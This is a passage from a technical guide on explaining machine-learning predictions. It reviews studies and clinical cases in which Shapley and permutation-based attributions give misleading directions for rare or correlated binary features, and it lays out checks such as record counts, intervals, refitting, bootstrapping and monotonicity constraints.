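Qu and colleagues studied only real patterns. They trained a logistic regression on 200,000 Amazon reviews in each of five product categories and took the words with the largest positive and negative coefficients. A language model then estimated what sentiment people would expect each word to convey. Its estimates closely matched participants' judgements (a correlation of 0.91 across 600 words), so the researchers could use it to select the unexpected words.

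Each of 300 participants then judged four such words. They said whether each word pointed to a positive or negative review, listed ways reviewers might use it, and decided whether the model should treat it as strong evidence. One group of 50, who had no help, chose the right direction 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The other five groups saw different kinds of information from the training data. The table shows which of them did significantly better than the group without help.

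| Information shown | Right direction | Right direction and accepted as strong evidence | Valid examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the word | No | Yes | Yes |
| Typical phrases containing the word | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of positive and negative reviews | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews and shares | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and shares | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People who saw only the shares, in a pie chart, usually accepted the direction but were no better at explaining it than people without help. They also rated the system no more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Both combinations improved these ratings. None of the tools made participants more confident in their answers.

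The study cannot show whether these tools help people reject a false pattern, because every word was predictive and a participant who believed whatever the chart showed would have scored well. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a model's behaviour without understanding it. They cite an experiment in which Schuff and others highlighted random words in reviews, and participants made up reasons why those words were predictive.

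The pie chart would also mislead a reader about B, because it shows an association rather than the effect of toggling B. A chart limited to records with A would show the right direction.

Whether a direction is right can also depend on the setting. The word "minutes" predicted positive reviews of car products, which customers could install in minutes, and negative reviews of pet products, which broke within minutes.

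### How analysts judged eight kinds of Shapley explanation

Qu and colleagues' participants became more accurate but not more confident, whereas those in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the 2026 audit of Shapley explanations mentioned earlier, became more confident but not more accurate. The audit's 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health.

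For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the record. Most reviews also included a bar chart of the four largest attributions, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The attributions were computed with one of eight variants of Shapley values, which differed only in how they replaced missing features. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing.

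The clearest variant draws each missing feature separately, and its odds of being called clear were 1.52 times the average. The most confusing variant replaces missing features with zeros, and its odds were 0.57 times the average. This ranking may not apply to tables of yes/no features, because zero is a natural value for an absent diagnosis but not for a person's age or blood pressure, and two of the five data sets had no categorical features.

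The clearest variant was not the most faithful to the model. The researchers tested faithfulness by removing features in order of their attributions and measuring how quickly the model became uncertain. In a second test, they restored features and measured how quickly it became confident again. Replacement with zeros did best on the first test. The best variant on the second took its replacement values only from records with certain model outputs. It scored 0.95, against 0.75 for the clearest variant, but participants tended to find it confusing. Both tests feed altered records to the model, so their results can also depend on extrapolation.

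No variant reliably improved decisions. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times those without an explanation. But the estimates were imprecise, and the 95% interval for the clearest variant, about 0.8 to 1.7, does not rule out a moderate benefit. Confidence rose most with conditional replacement, where the odds of a higher rating were 1.58 times those without an explanation.

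Participants did not say whether any attribution had an implausible direction, so we cannot tell from the audit how they would react to one. The audit does show that a reader calling an explanation clear is poor evidence that it is faithful.

### Diseases that appear protective in recent clinical papers

Medical researchers now often publish SHAP explanations of models that use yes/no diagnoses. Chen, Yuan and Ma (2026), in *Interpretable gradient boosting machine model for predicting in-hospital mortality*, studied patients with heart injury caused by sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hypertension ranked second in importance, and they suggest that it may "paradoxically" reduce the risk of death. They say much the same about diabetes. Their counts for 769 patients, 101 of whom died in hospital, show that the pattern extends well beyond these two diagnoses.

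| Recorded disease | Patients with it | Died with it | Died without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 629 (82%) | 9.9% | 27.9% |
| Heart failure | 461 (60%) | 9.1% | 19.2% |
| Cardiovascular disease | 413 (54%) | 9.7% | 17.1% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 389 (51%) | 9.0% | 17.4% |
| Diabetes | 343 (45%) | 9.0% | 16.4% |
| Chronic lung disease | 299 (39%) | 9.7% | 15.3% |

Chance probably doesn't explain the 18-point gap for hypertension, which has a standard error of only 4 points. Most patients have hypertension, which is the less familiar kind of imbalance. In an additive model, the formula b(x−p) would therefore give a patient without hypertension an attribution 4.5 times as large as that of a patient with it. Readers would see its absence as a serious warning sign and its presence as slightly reassuring.

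Chen and colleagues give biological reasons. Long-term high blood pressure thickens the heart muscle, which may help the heart cope with sepsis, and drugs for blood pressure or diabetes may protect the heart. They add that causal claims about diabetes need larger studies. They do not report how hypertension correlates with the other features.

Separate biological reasons seem less likely when the direction is the same for all six diseases. One shared cause could be incomplete records for patients who died quickly. Another could be how patients were selected, since all of them had a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Heart failure and kidney disease can raise troponin by themselves, so patients with these diseases may have qualified with milder sepsis. This would resemble the earlier example of breakfast and blood glucose. We cannot tell from the published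 counts which explanation is right.

The same paper's explanation for a single patient shows the opposite effect, as the absence of diabetes lowered that patient's predicted risk. Interactions in the model could produce this reversal, but the researchers do not discuss it. The simplified model they put online for doctors uses neither hypertension nor diabetes and performed about as well as the full model.

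In *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease*, Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten (2026) found that two models gave different results for dysphagia, or difficulty swallowing, which occurred in 10.7% of about 89,000 US hospital stays. In a logistic regression, dysphagia appeared protective, with an odds ratio for death of 0.57 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.64). In a boosted-tree model, it was among the influential features, and SHAP showed that it could raise the predicted risk in some patients.

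Alkam and colleagues suggest that a diagnosis of dysphagia (difficulty swallowing) leads staff to take precautions, that hospitals differ in how they record it, and that its effect depends on other conditions. They reviewed the correlations between features but give no figures in describing that review. The regression also held malnutrition and pneumonia from inhaled food fixed. Dysphagia can kill through both, so the odds ratio may leave out much of its harm.

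Researchers may also judge implausible directions inconsistently. In *Cardiac troponin T and 28-day mortality in traumatic brain injury* (2026), drugs that raise blood pressure were associated with fewer deaths in hospital. The researchers attribute this to bias, partly because patients who die early never receive the drugs. But they propose that an unexpected pattern involving hypertension may arise because the disease or the drugs for it protect patients.

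Listing the diagnoses that occur together can make such results easier to judge. *Sleep apnea is associated with reduced in-hospital mortality* (2025) does this for people admitted with acute heart disease, although it compares matched patients instead of using SHAP. Patients with sleep apnea more often had obesity and hypertension, but less often had a heart attack, a stroke or shock. They may have died less often because they arrived with less deadly conditions.

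A plausible direction needs checking too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, studied a type of liver abscess that can return after treatment. In the training data, it returned in 32% of patients with diabetes and 14% of those without, as a doctor might expect. In 107 patients from another hospital, the figures were 19% and 21%. With so few patients, the difference between the hospitals could partly be due to chance. But SHAP values do not use the outcomes, so they would give diabetes the same direction in the second hospital even if the association had disappeared there.

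### Why cases cannot show how often this happens

These clinical examples show how care, record-keeping and correlated conditions can produce an implausible direction. They are not evidence about sign errors from a handful of records, because hypertension was common and dysphagia occurred in thousands of hospital stays.

Published cases also don't show how often implausible directions occur. They overrepresent surprises because researchers are more likely to discuss a disease that appears protective than a direction that looks normal. To estimate a rate, someone would have to choose models without knowing their explanations, ask experts to write down the direction they expect for each feature, and then compare those directions with the explanations.

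Even that would miss errors that match expectations. If B had no real effect, chance would make it look harmful about as often as protective. A doctor who expects B to be harmful would question only the protective result and take the harmful one as confirmation.

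## Checks before trusting the direction of an explanation

An analyst should run the same checks whether an explanation's direction is plausible or surprising, because either can be wrong. No single check detects every source of error. The easiest checks need only the training table and a few extra predictions, while the most demanding require training new models.

### Count the records behind the comparison

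An analyst can start by counting the training records with and without the feature, and the positive outcomes in each group. For B, there are 40 records, 12 of them positive, which is a reason to doubt the negative sign.

The count should cover the records being compared in the explanation. The toggle effect of B for a record with A compares the 40 records that have both features with the 260 that have only A, not with all 960 that lack B. When 96% of records have a feature, the group that may be too small is the 4% without it.

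No single record count is enough for every effect, because smaller effects need more records to detect. For example, the 260 records with A alone contribute a standard error of 3 points, so a drop of 2 points would remain undetectable even with unlimited records with B.

Counting records reveals which directions depend on only a handful of them, but not problems caused by correlation or by something missing from the data. For example, most of the sepsis patients described earlier had hypertension, yet its apparent protective effect was still hard to believe.

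### Tabulate combinations of features

The next check is a table of counts for each pair of binary features. As with A and B, the table can show that a combination of values never occurs in the training data, even when the correlation between the features is low.

Fifty binary features form 1,225 pairs, too many to check by eye, so a program can list the suspicious cells by comparing each combination's observed count with the count expected if the features were independent. If A and B were independent, B would be expected without A in 0.70 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 28 records. It occurs without A in none, which chance cannot plausibly explain. When two features are both as rare as B, the cell where they occur together may be empty by chance, but the model still has no data for it.

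Checking features in pairs can also miss a gap in the data. If doctors combine any two of three drugs but never prescribe all three, every table of two drugs looks complete. Fifty features have 19,600 combinations of three, most of them too rare to interpret, so knowing how people collected the data is more useful here than listing more combinations. The table also cannot include a variable that nobody recorded, such as the intensive care that pneumonia patients with asthma received.

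### Mark the inputs that fall in an empty cell

A feature combination with no training records matters only if the explanation uses it. The analyst can save every altered input that the explanation software sends to the model and mark those whose combination doesn't appear in the training table. The record being explained needs the same check, since a held-out record may also have a new combination.

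The analyst can then check how much the marked inputs could change the result. A predicted probability must lie between 0% and 100%, so recalculating the explanation at those two extremes is enough. The table shows this calculation for the prediction for B without A.

| Explanation | When it uses the empty cell | Result at 0% | Result at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle effect of B, record with both | Never | −10 points | −10 points |
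| Toggle effect of A, record with both | Always | +30 points | −70 points |
| Average toggle effect of B, all records | In 700 of 1,000 records | −10 points | +60 points |
| Shapley value of B, marginal replacement | When B is added before A | −9.6 points | +25.4 points |

Only the toggle effect of B keeps its sign.

An analyst who leaves out the marked inputs has to remove them in pairs. Hooker and Mentch consider averaging only the parts of each record's curve that real data support, but warn that this could attribute one feature's effect to another. This happens in the invented data. With B switched on, only the 300 records with A have a supported prediction, and the average is 30%. With B switched off, all 1,000 records have one, and the average is 19%. The difference of +11 points is mostly the effect of A. If the analyst instead keeps only records for which both predictions are supported,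 the average toggle effect is −10 points.

Exact matching stops working when there are many features. The analyst can still check the changed feature against the few features it is known to depend on, or use a distance measure such as Foote and Krizanc's. Neither method shows whether the prediction for an unfamiliar input is wrong.

### Put an interval on the effect

The 95% interval for B's toggle effect, calculated earlier, runs from −25 to +5 points. Reporting this interval alongside the attribution shows readers that the direction is uncertain.

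With many features, some intervals will exclude zero by chance. If none of 50 features had any effect, two or three of their 95% intervals would exclude zero on average. Ewald and colleagues advise correcting for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction for 50 features would widen B's interval to about −36 to +16 points. For a feature with only a few records, the usual formula is unreliable, so the analyst should use an exact method.

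An interval accounts only for sampling error. More records would narrow it around −10 points even if the drop came entirely from better care for patients with B. An interval also applies only to the comparison it was computed for, so one around B's association would give little information about B's toggle effect.

### Compare marginal and conditional results

An analyst can check whether correlation affects an explanation by computing it with both marginal and conditional replacement. In the additive model, B's Shapley value is −9.6 points with marginal replacement and +1.4 points with conditional replacement. Because the signs differ, reporting only one of these values will mislead some readers.

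The two methods may appear to disagree only because they were set up differently or run with too few samples, so Sarpong and Commey suggest checking for these causes in order. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and define the features in the same way, then that they use the same replacement rules and reference records. The analyst then measures each method's approximation error by running it again with many more samples. The methods really disagree only if the difference remains after these checks.

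Marginal and conditional replacement can agree on the sign of a feature's effect even when switching that feature on moves the prediction the other way, so their agreement is limited evidence of direction. In the tree that splits on B first, marginal replacement gives B +0.9 points and conditional replacement gives +1.4, but switching B on in a record with A lowers the prediction by 10 points.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorems cover methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, and which treat an additive model one feature at a time. For a flexible model such as a neural network, a user who sees only these attributions may do no better than random guessing at whether raising a feature raises the output.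 The proof considers the worst case. It also assumes features with many possible values, so it does not directly cover binary features, but the tree shows that they can have the same problem.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly, as often as necessary. For a binary feature in one record, this takes one extra prediction, made with that feature switched. The change in the prediction, or toggle effect, is therefore a good check on any more elaborate attribution of the same feature, provided that both inputs resemble the training data.

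### Toggle dependent features together

When two features usually occur together, the analyst can switch both off at once. For a record with A and B, this lowers the prediction from 30% to 10%. The training data contain 40 records with both features and 700 with neither, so the model isn't extrapolating for either prediction.

This 20-point effect is also easier to estimate than B's separate effect. Its standard error is about 7.3 points, mostly because of the same 40 records, and its 95% interval runs from about +6 to +34 points. The data support the claim that the two features together raise the prediction, but they cannot show whether B alone raises or lowers it.

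The grouped toggle does not divide the 20 points between A and B. A doctor who wants to know the effect of B in a patient who has A still needs the toggle effect of B, with its wide interval. The analyst also has to choose the groups, preferably before seeing the explanation, using the table of counts or a known rule, such as a diagnosis that always implies another. A very large group may give a reliable effect that is too broad to be useful.

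### Refit the model without the feature

The remaining ways to avoid unrealistic inputs need at least one more model. Hooker and Mentch recommend several importance scores that replace ordinary shuffling. In the formulas below, a positive score means that the error rises. (The paper describes the refitting scores in the same way but prints the two losses in the opposite order.)

$$VI_j^{C} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{c,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \right]$$

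$$VI_j^{D} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ L\big(y_i, f^{-j}(x_i)\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \right]$$

$$VI_j^{\pi L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ L\big(y_i, f^{\pi,j}(x_i)\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \right]$$

The conditional score, C, keeps the original model f and draws new values of feature j that fit the record's other features. The dropping score, D, compares f with a model trained without feature j. The score πL uses a model trained after the analyst shuffles feature j, which makes the feature useless but keeps the number of inputs the same. Both refitted models predict on real records, so neither has to extrapolate to artificial ones.

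Hooker and Mentch proved that these scores agree closely for a linear regression when the features depend on each other linearly. Apart from a constant factor and a term that becomes negligible in large samples, each score per record is

$$\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j \mid x_{-j})$$

where β is the feature's coefficient and the variance is the part of the feature that the other features cannot predict. Ordinary shuffling uses the feature's whole variance instead. In the ten-feature simulation described earlier, the new scores ranked the features in the same order for a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression, apart from random variation.

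The formula also explains why both features in a correlated pair get low scores. When the analyst removes one, the other still provides similar information. The two near-duplicate features in the earlier regression example are an extreme case.

| Feature removed before refitting | Variation explained by the new model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | – |
| First | 7.8% | 1.7 points |
| Second | 9.0% | 0.5 points |
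| Both | 0% | 9.5 points |

An analyst who deletes every low-scoring feature might delete both features in a correlated pair and lose all the information they share. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable test they know for this is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and train the model again. Testing 50 features this way would require training 50 extra models for the single features and 1,225 for all the pairs, so the table of combinations can help the analyst choose which pairs to test.

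### Bicycle hire and the value of a second model

Hooker and Mentch compared ordinary permutation importance with the score πL on a public data set of bicycle rentals. They trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly rentals from 14 features. Many features ranked about the same under both scores, but temperature was important under ordinary shuffling and quite unimportant after retraining. Someone selecting features by the ordinary score might have kept temperature instead of the year, which could have made the later analysis worse.

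Ewald and colleagues used a daily version of the data with 731 days and 12 features. In their random forest, temperature was among the six most important features whether they measured importance by ordinary shuffling or by dropping each feature and refitting the model, although the two rankings differed. Temperature's low rank in the hourly data therefore does not show that temperature matters little for bicycle hire. Season, month and other weather measurements can provide some of the same information, and how much they provide depends on the data and the model.

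A simulation by Ewald and colleagues gives clearer evidence because the true relationships are known. They generated 10,000 records in which one feature was a noisy copy of another and both were unrelated to the outcome. A linear model with interactions explained over 99% of the variation in the test data, but it included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, whose two parts nearly cancel in unshuffled records. Ordinary shuffling broke the correlation between the two features and made both look relevant. Dropping a feature and refitting the model did not.

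### What refitting shows about B

Dropping B and refitting raises the invented model's mean squared error from 0.1338 to 0.1341, an increase of about 0.3%. Like the other importance scores, this increase doesn't show whether B raises or lowers the prediction. To find the direction, the analyst can compare the two models' predictions for a record with both features. The difference is the same 8.7-point drop that conditional replacement gave when A was already known, and it isn't affected by any empty cell.

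Refitting does not make a rare feature easier to measure. Few records in a held-out set of 250 would have B, so even if the model's probabilities were exactly right, dropping B would appear to improve its accuracy about 37% of the time.

A score of zero is also hard to interpret. Ewald and colleagues show that it rules out an association with the outcome only under strong conditions, such as the model predicting the probabilities as well as any model could. For example, if a minimum leaf size stops a tree from using B, dropping B doesn't change the prediction, whatever B's real effect is.

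Conditional shuffling avoids retraining the main model, but the analyst must know which feature values occur together. This is easy for B, because shuffling it separately among records with A and records without A never creates a combination that is absent from the data. With many features, the matching groups soon become too small, and the analyst needs a model of how the features depend on each other.

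Borgonovo and colleagues propose one such method, which converts each feature to a normal distribution, predicts it from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors among the records and converts the results back. They prove that the new records follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they depend on each other in the same way as variables in a multivariate normal distribution. A Gaussian copula fits a rule such as "B only with A" poorly, because it gives B without A some chance of occurring unless the hidden normal variables are perfectly correlated.

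An alternative based on accumulated local effects moves each record only a short distance along a feature's range. This works well for features like age or temperature. A binary feature has no values in between, so the method has to switch it completely, which can still produce a combination of values that never appears in the training data.

### Resample and retrain

To see how much an explanation depends on chance, the analyst can train the model many times with different random seeds and record the sign of the attribution each time. Each run should also use a new bootstrap sample (training records drawn with replacement), because runs that differ only in their seed can all reflect the same accident in the data.

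*RoSHAP* (Xiang, 2026) uses the bootstrap to estimate a distribution of SHAP values for each feature instead of a single value. Its score is higher for features whose attributions are active, strong and stable. In simulations and on real data, the method identified relevant features better than a single run did. The score is designed for ranking, so an analyst interested in direction should also report the share of runs with each sign. Averaging the models can hide disagreement about the sign.

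*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) gives a medical example of why one run is not enough. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one model from an ensemble trained on the Framingham data, but they ranked at the bottom in some of the other models.

The bootstrap can miss problems with rare features because it only reuses existing records. The invented data has no record with B but without A, so no bootstrap sample will have one either. If a feature occurs in three records and all three are positive, every bootstrap sample that includes the feature will also show a rate of 100%. The sign may then look stable even though it depends on three people.

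Another check is to shuffle the outcomes and retrain, which shows what attributions look like when a feature has no relation to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues describe this test for importance scores. To adapt it to B's direction, the analyst can shuffle outcomes only among the 300 records with A, which leaves A's effect intact. B's toggle effect would be at least 10 points from zero in about 30% of the shuffled data sets, so an effect of this size is unremarkable for a feature with only 40 records.

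### Fix the direction in advance

An analyst who is sure of a feature's direction can build it into the model. Software for boosted trees offers monotonicity constraints, which reject splits and limit leaf values that would move the prediction the wrong way. A lender might require that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk of default.

In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much monotonicity constraints reduced AUC on five public credit data sets, using three software libraries. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The reduction ranged from almost nothing to 2.9%. It was typically below 0.2% on large data sets and around 2–3% on smaller ones with many constrained features.

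Koklev chose the constraints from economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data, and checked that each feature's numbers were in the expected order. Features with mixed evidence were left unconstrained. This last rule is the important one for a rare feature, because its training records may provide very little evidence.

Suppose an analyst requires B never to lower the prediction. The best fit is then 38.7% for every record with A, whether or not it has B, and the toggle effect of B changes from −10 points to zero. On the invented training data, the constraint reduces the AUC from 0.702 to 0.699, or about 0.5%. This small loss doesn't show that the constraint was harmless, because it is small mainly due to B being rare and would be just as small if the 10-point drop were real.

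A constraint can correct an error caused by a few unrepresentative records, but it can also hide a true pattern. If the pneumonia researchers had required asthma never to lower the predicted risk of death, they would have missed the clue that made them distrust the rest of the network. It is safer to train an unconstrained model first, then investigate and report any direction that the constraint would change.

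### Why deletion tests can share the fault

Researchers often judge an explanation with a deletion test, removing the features it ranks highest to see how quickly the prediction changes. This test also alters the model's inputs, as in the audit of Shapley explanations, so it can be wrong in the same way as the explanation.

If an explanation ranks A first for the record with both features, a deletion test checks that ranking by removing A, which moves the record into the empty cell. The prediction then falls from 30% to 0% in the additive model, which makes the ranking look excellent, but stays at 30% in the tree that splits on B first, which makes it look worthless. The Shapley values also depend on the prediction for the empty cell. If that prediction is too low, A gets too much credit, and an explanation that ranks A first then scores well on the deletion test because of the same error.

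The outcome that the model predicts also affects the score, as Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found. They trained two kinds of neural network on four data sets of measurements over time, explained the predictions with five methods and replaced parts of each series in several ways. They calculated a degradation score:

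$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(q_i^{\text{least}} - q_i^{\text{most}}\right)$$

Here q is the predicted probability of the original class after i replacements, starting with either the least or most important points, and m is the number of steps. A high score means that replacing the supposedly important points lowers this probability more than replacing the supposedly unimportant ones.

The average score often hid a large difference between classes. To show this difference, Baer and colleagues subtracted half the gap between the two classes' scores from the average. In one case, this reduced the score from 0.173 to 0.000, so almost the whole result came from one class. The replacement methods with the best averages often had the largest differences between classes.

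They suggest that a network may associate the replacement value with one class. If so, replacing important points with zeros can strengthen a prediction of that class instead of weakening it. The same effect occurs in the invented data. For the record with A and B, the model gives a negative outcome a probability of 70%. Deleting both features raises this to 90%, so a test that scores explanations by how much the model's confidence falls would give even a correct explanation a poor score. For the 700 records with neither feature, replacing values with zeros changes nothing, so every explanation scores zero.

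In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) built eight artificial data sets in which they knew where the distinguishing pattern was. In one class the pattern was either twice as strong or twice as long as in the other. Explanations located the pattern better for the stronger or longer class in seven data sets. By the degradation score, explanations were better for the other class in six. Within each class and data set, the correlation between the two measures ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29.

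The degradation score may still have been right in some of these cases. A network may recognise a pattern from its edges alone, and an explanation that highlights only the edges would then be faithful but score badly on location. Both studies used neural networks on time series, and neither examined the direction of rare binary features. Still, their results show that a good deletion score is weak evidence that an explanation highlights what distinguishes the classes. Researchers who use such tests should report each class separately and try several replacement values. Removing the top features and retraining, as Decker and colleagues did, avoids the unfamiliar inputs but takes much more computation.

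### What a report of an explanation should state

Many published explanations leave out the choices that determine their signs. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them, though it is not an agreed standard. Researchers would identify the model, the exact output, the features and how they are grouped, the reference records, the replacement rule, the sampling procedure and the method's mathematical guarantees. They would also report random seeds and approximation error, test whether the attributions change when the model's weights are randomised, measure faithfulness and stability, and list the failures most likely in that setting.

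Their worked credit-model example shows why rare features need more detail. It reports a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio, but a list of correlations would miss the link between A and B. It also includes the note "exact computation; no sampling error", which is true of the Shapley calculation for a fixed model and reference sample, but readers could easily think the direction itself is certain. The table lists suggested additions.

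| The checklist asks for | For a rare binary feature, also state |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Any penalty, minimum leaf size or constraint that affects the feature |
| Feature definitions and grouping | What 0 and 1 mean, and which other columns overlap with the feature |
| Reference records | How many of them have the feature |
| Replacement rule | The share of altered inputs in empty cells, and whether they could change the sign |
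| Seeds and approximation error | The number of training records with the feature, and an interval for its effect |
| Likely failures | Features that always or never occur with it, and the effect of toggling them together |

For the record with A=1 and B=1, a short report might read:

The model predicts a 30% chance of a positive outcome, and 40% when we switch off only B. This difference of −10 points is based on 40 training records with B, and its 95% interval runs from −25 to +5 points, so the data do not establish its direction. All 40 records also have A, so we have no data on B without A. Switching off both features lowers the prediction to 10%. These figures describe the model's predictions, not what would happen if someone removed B in the real world.
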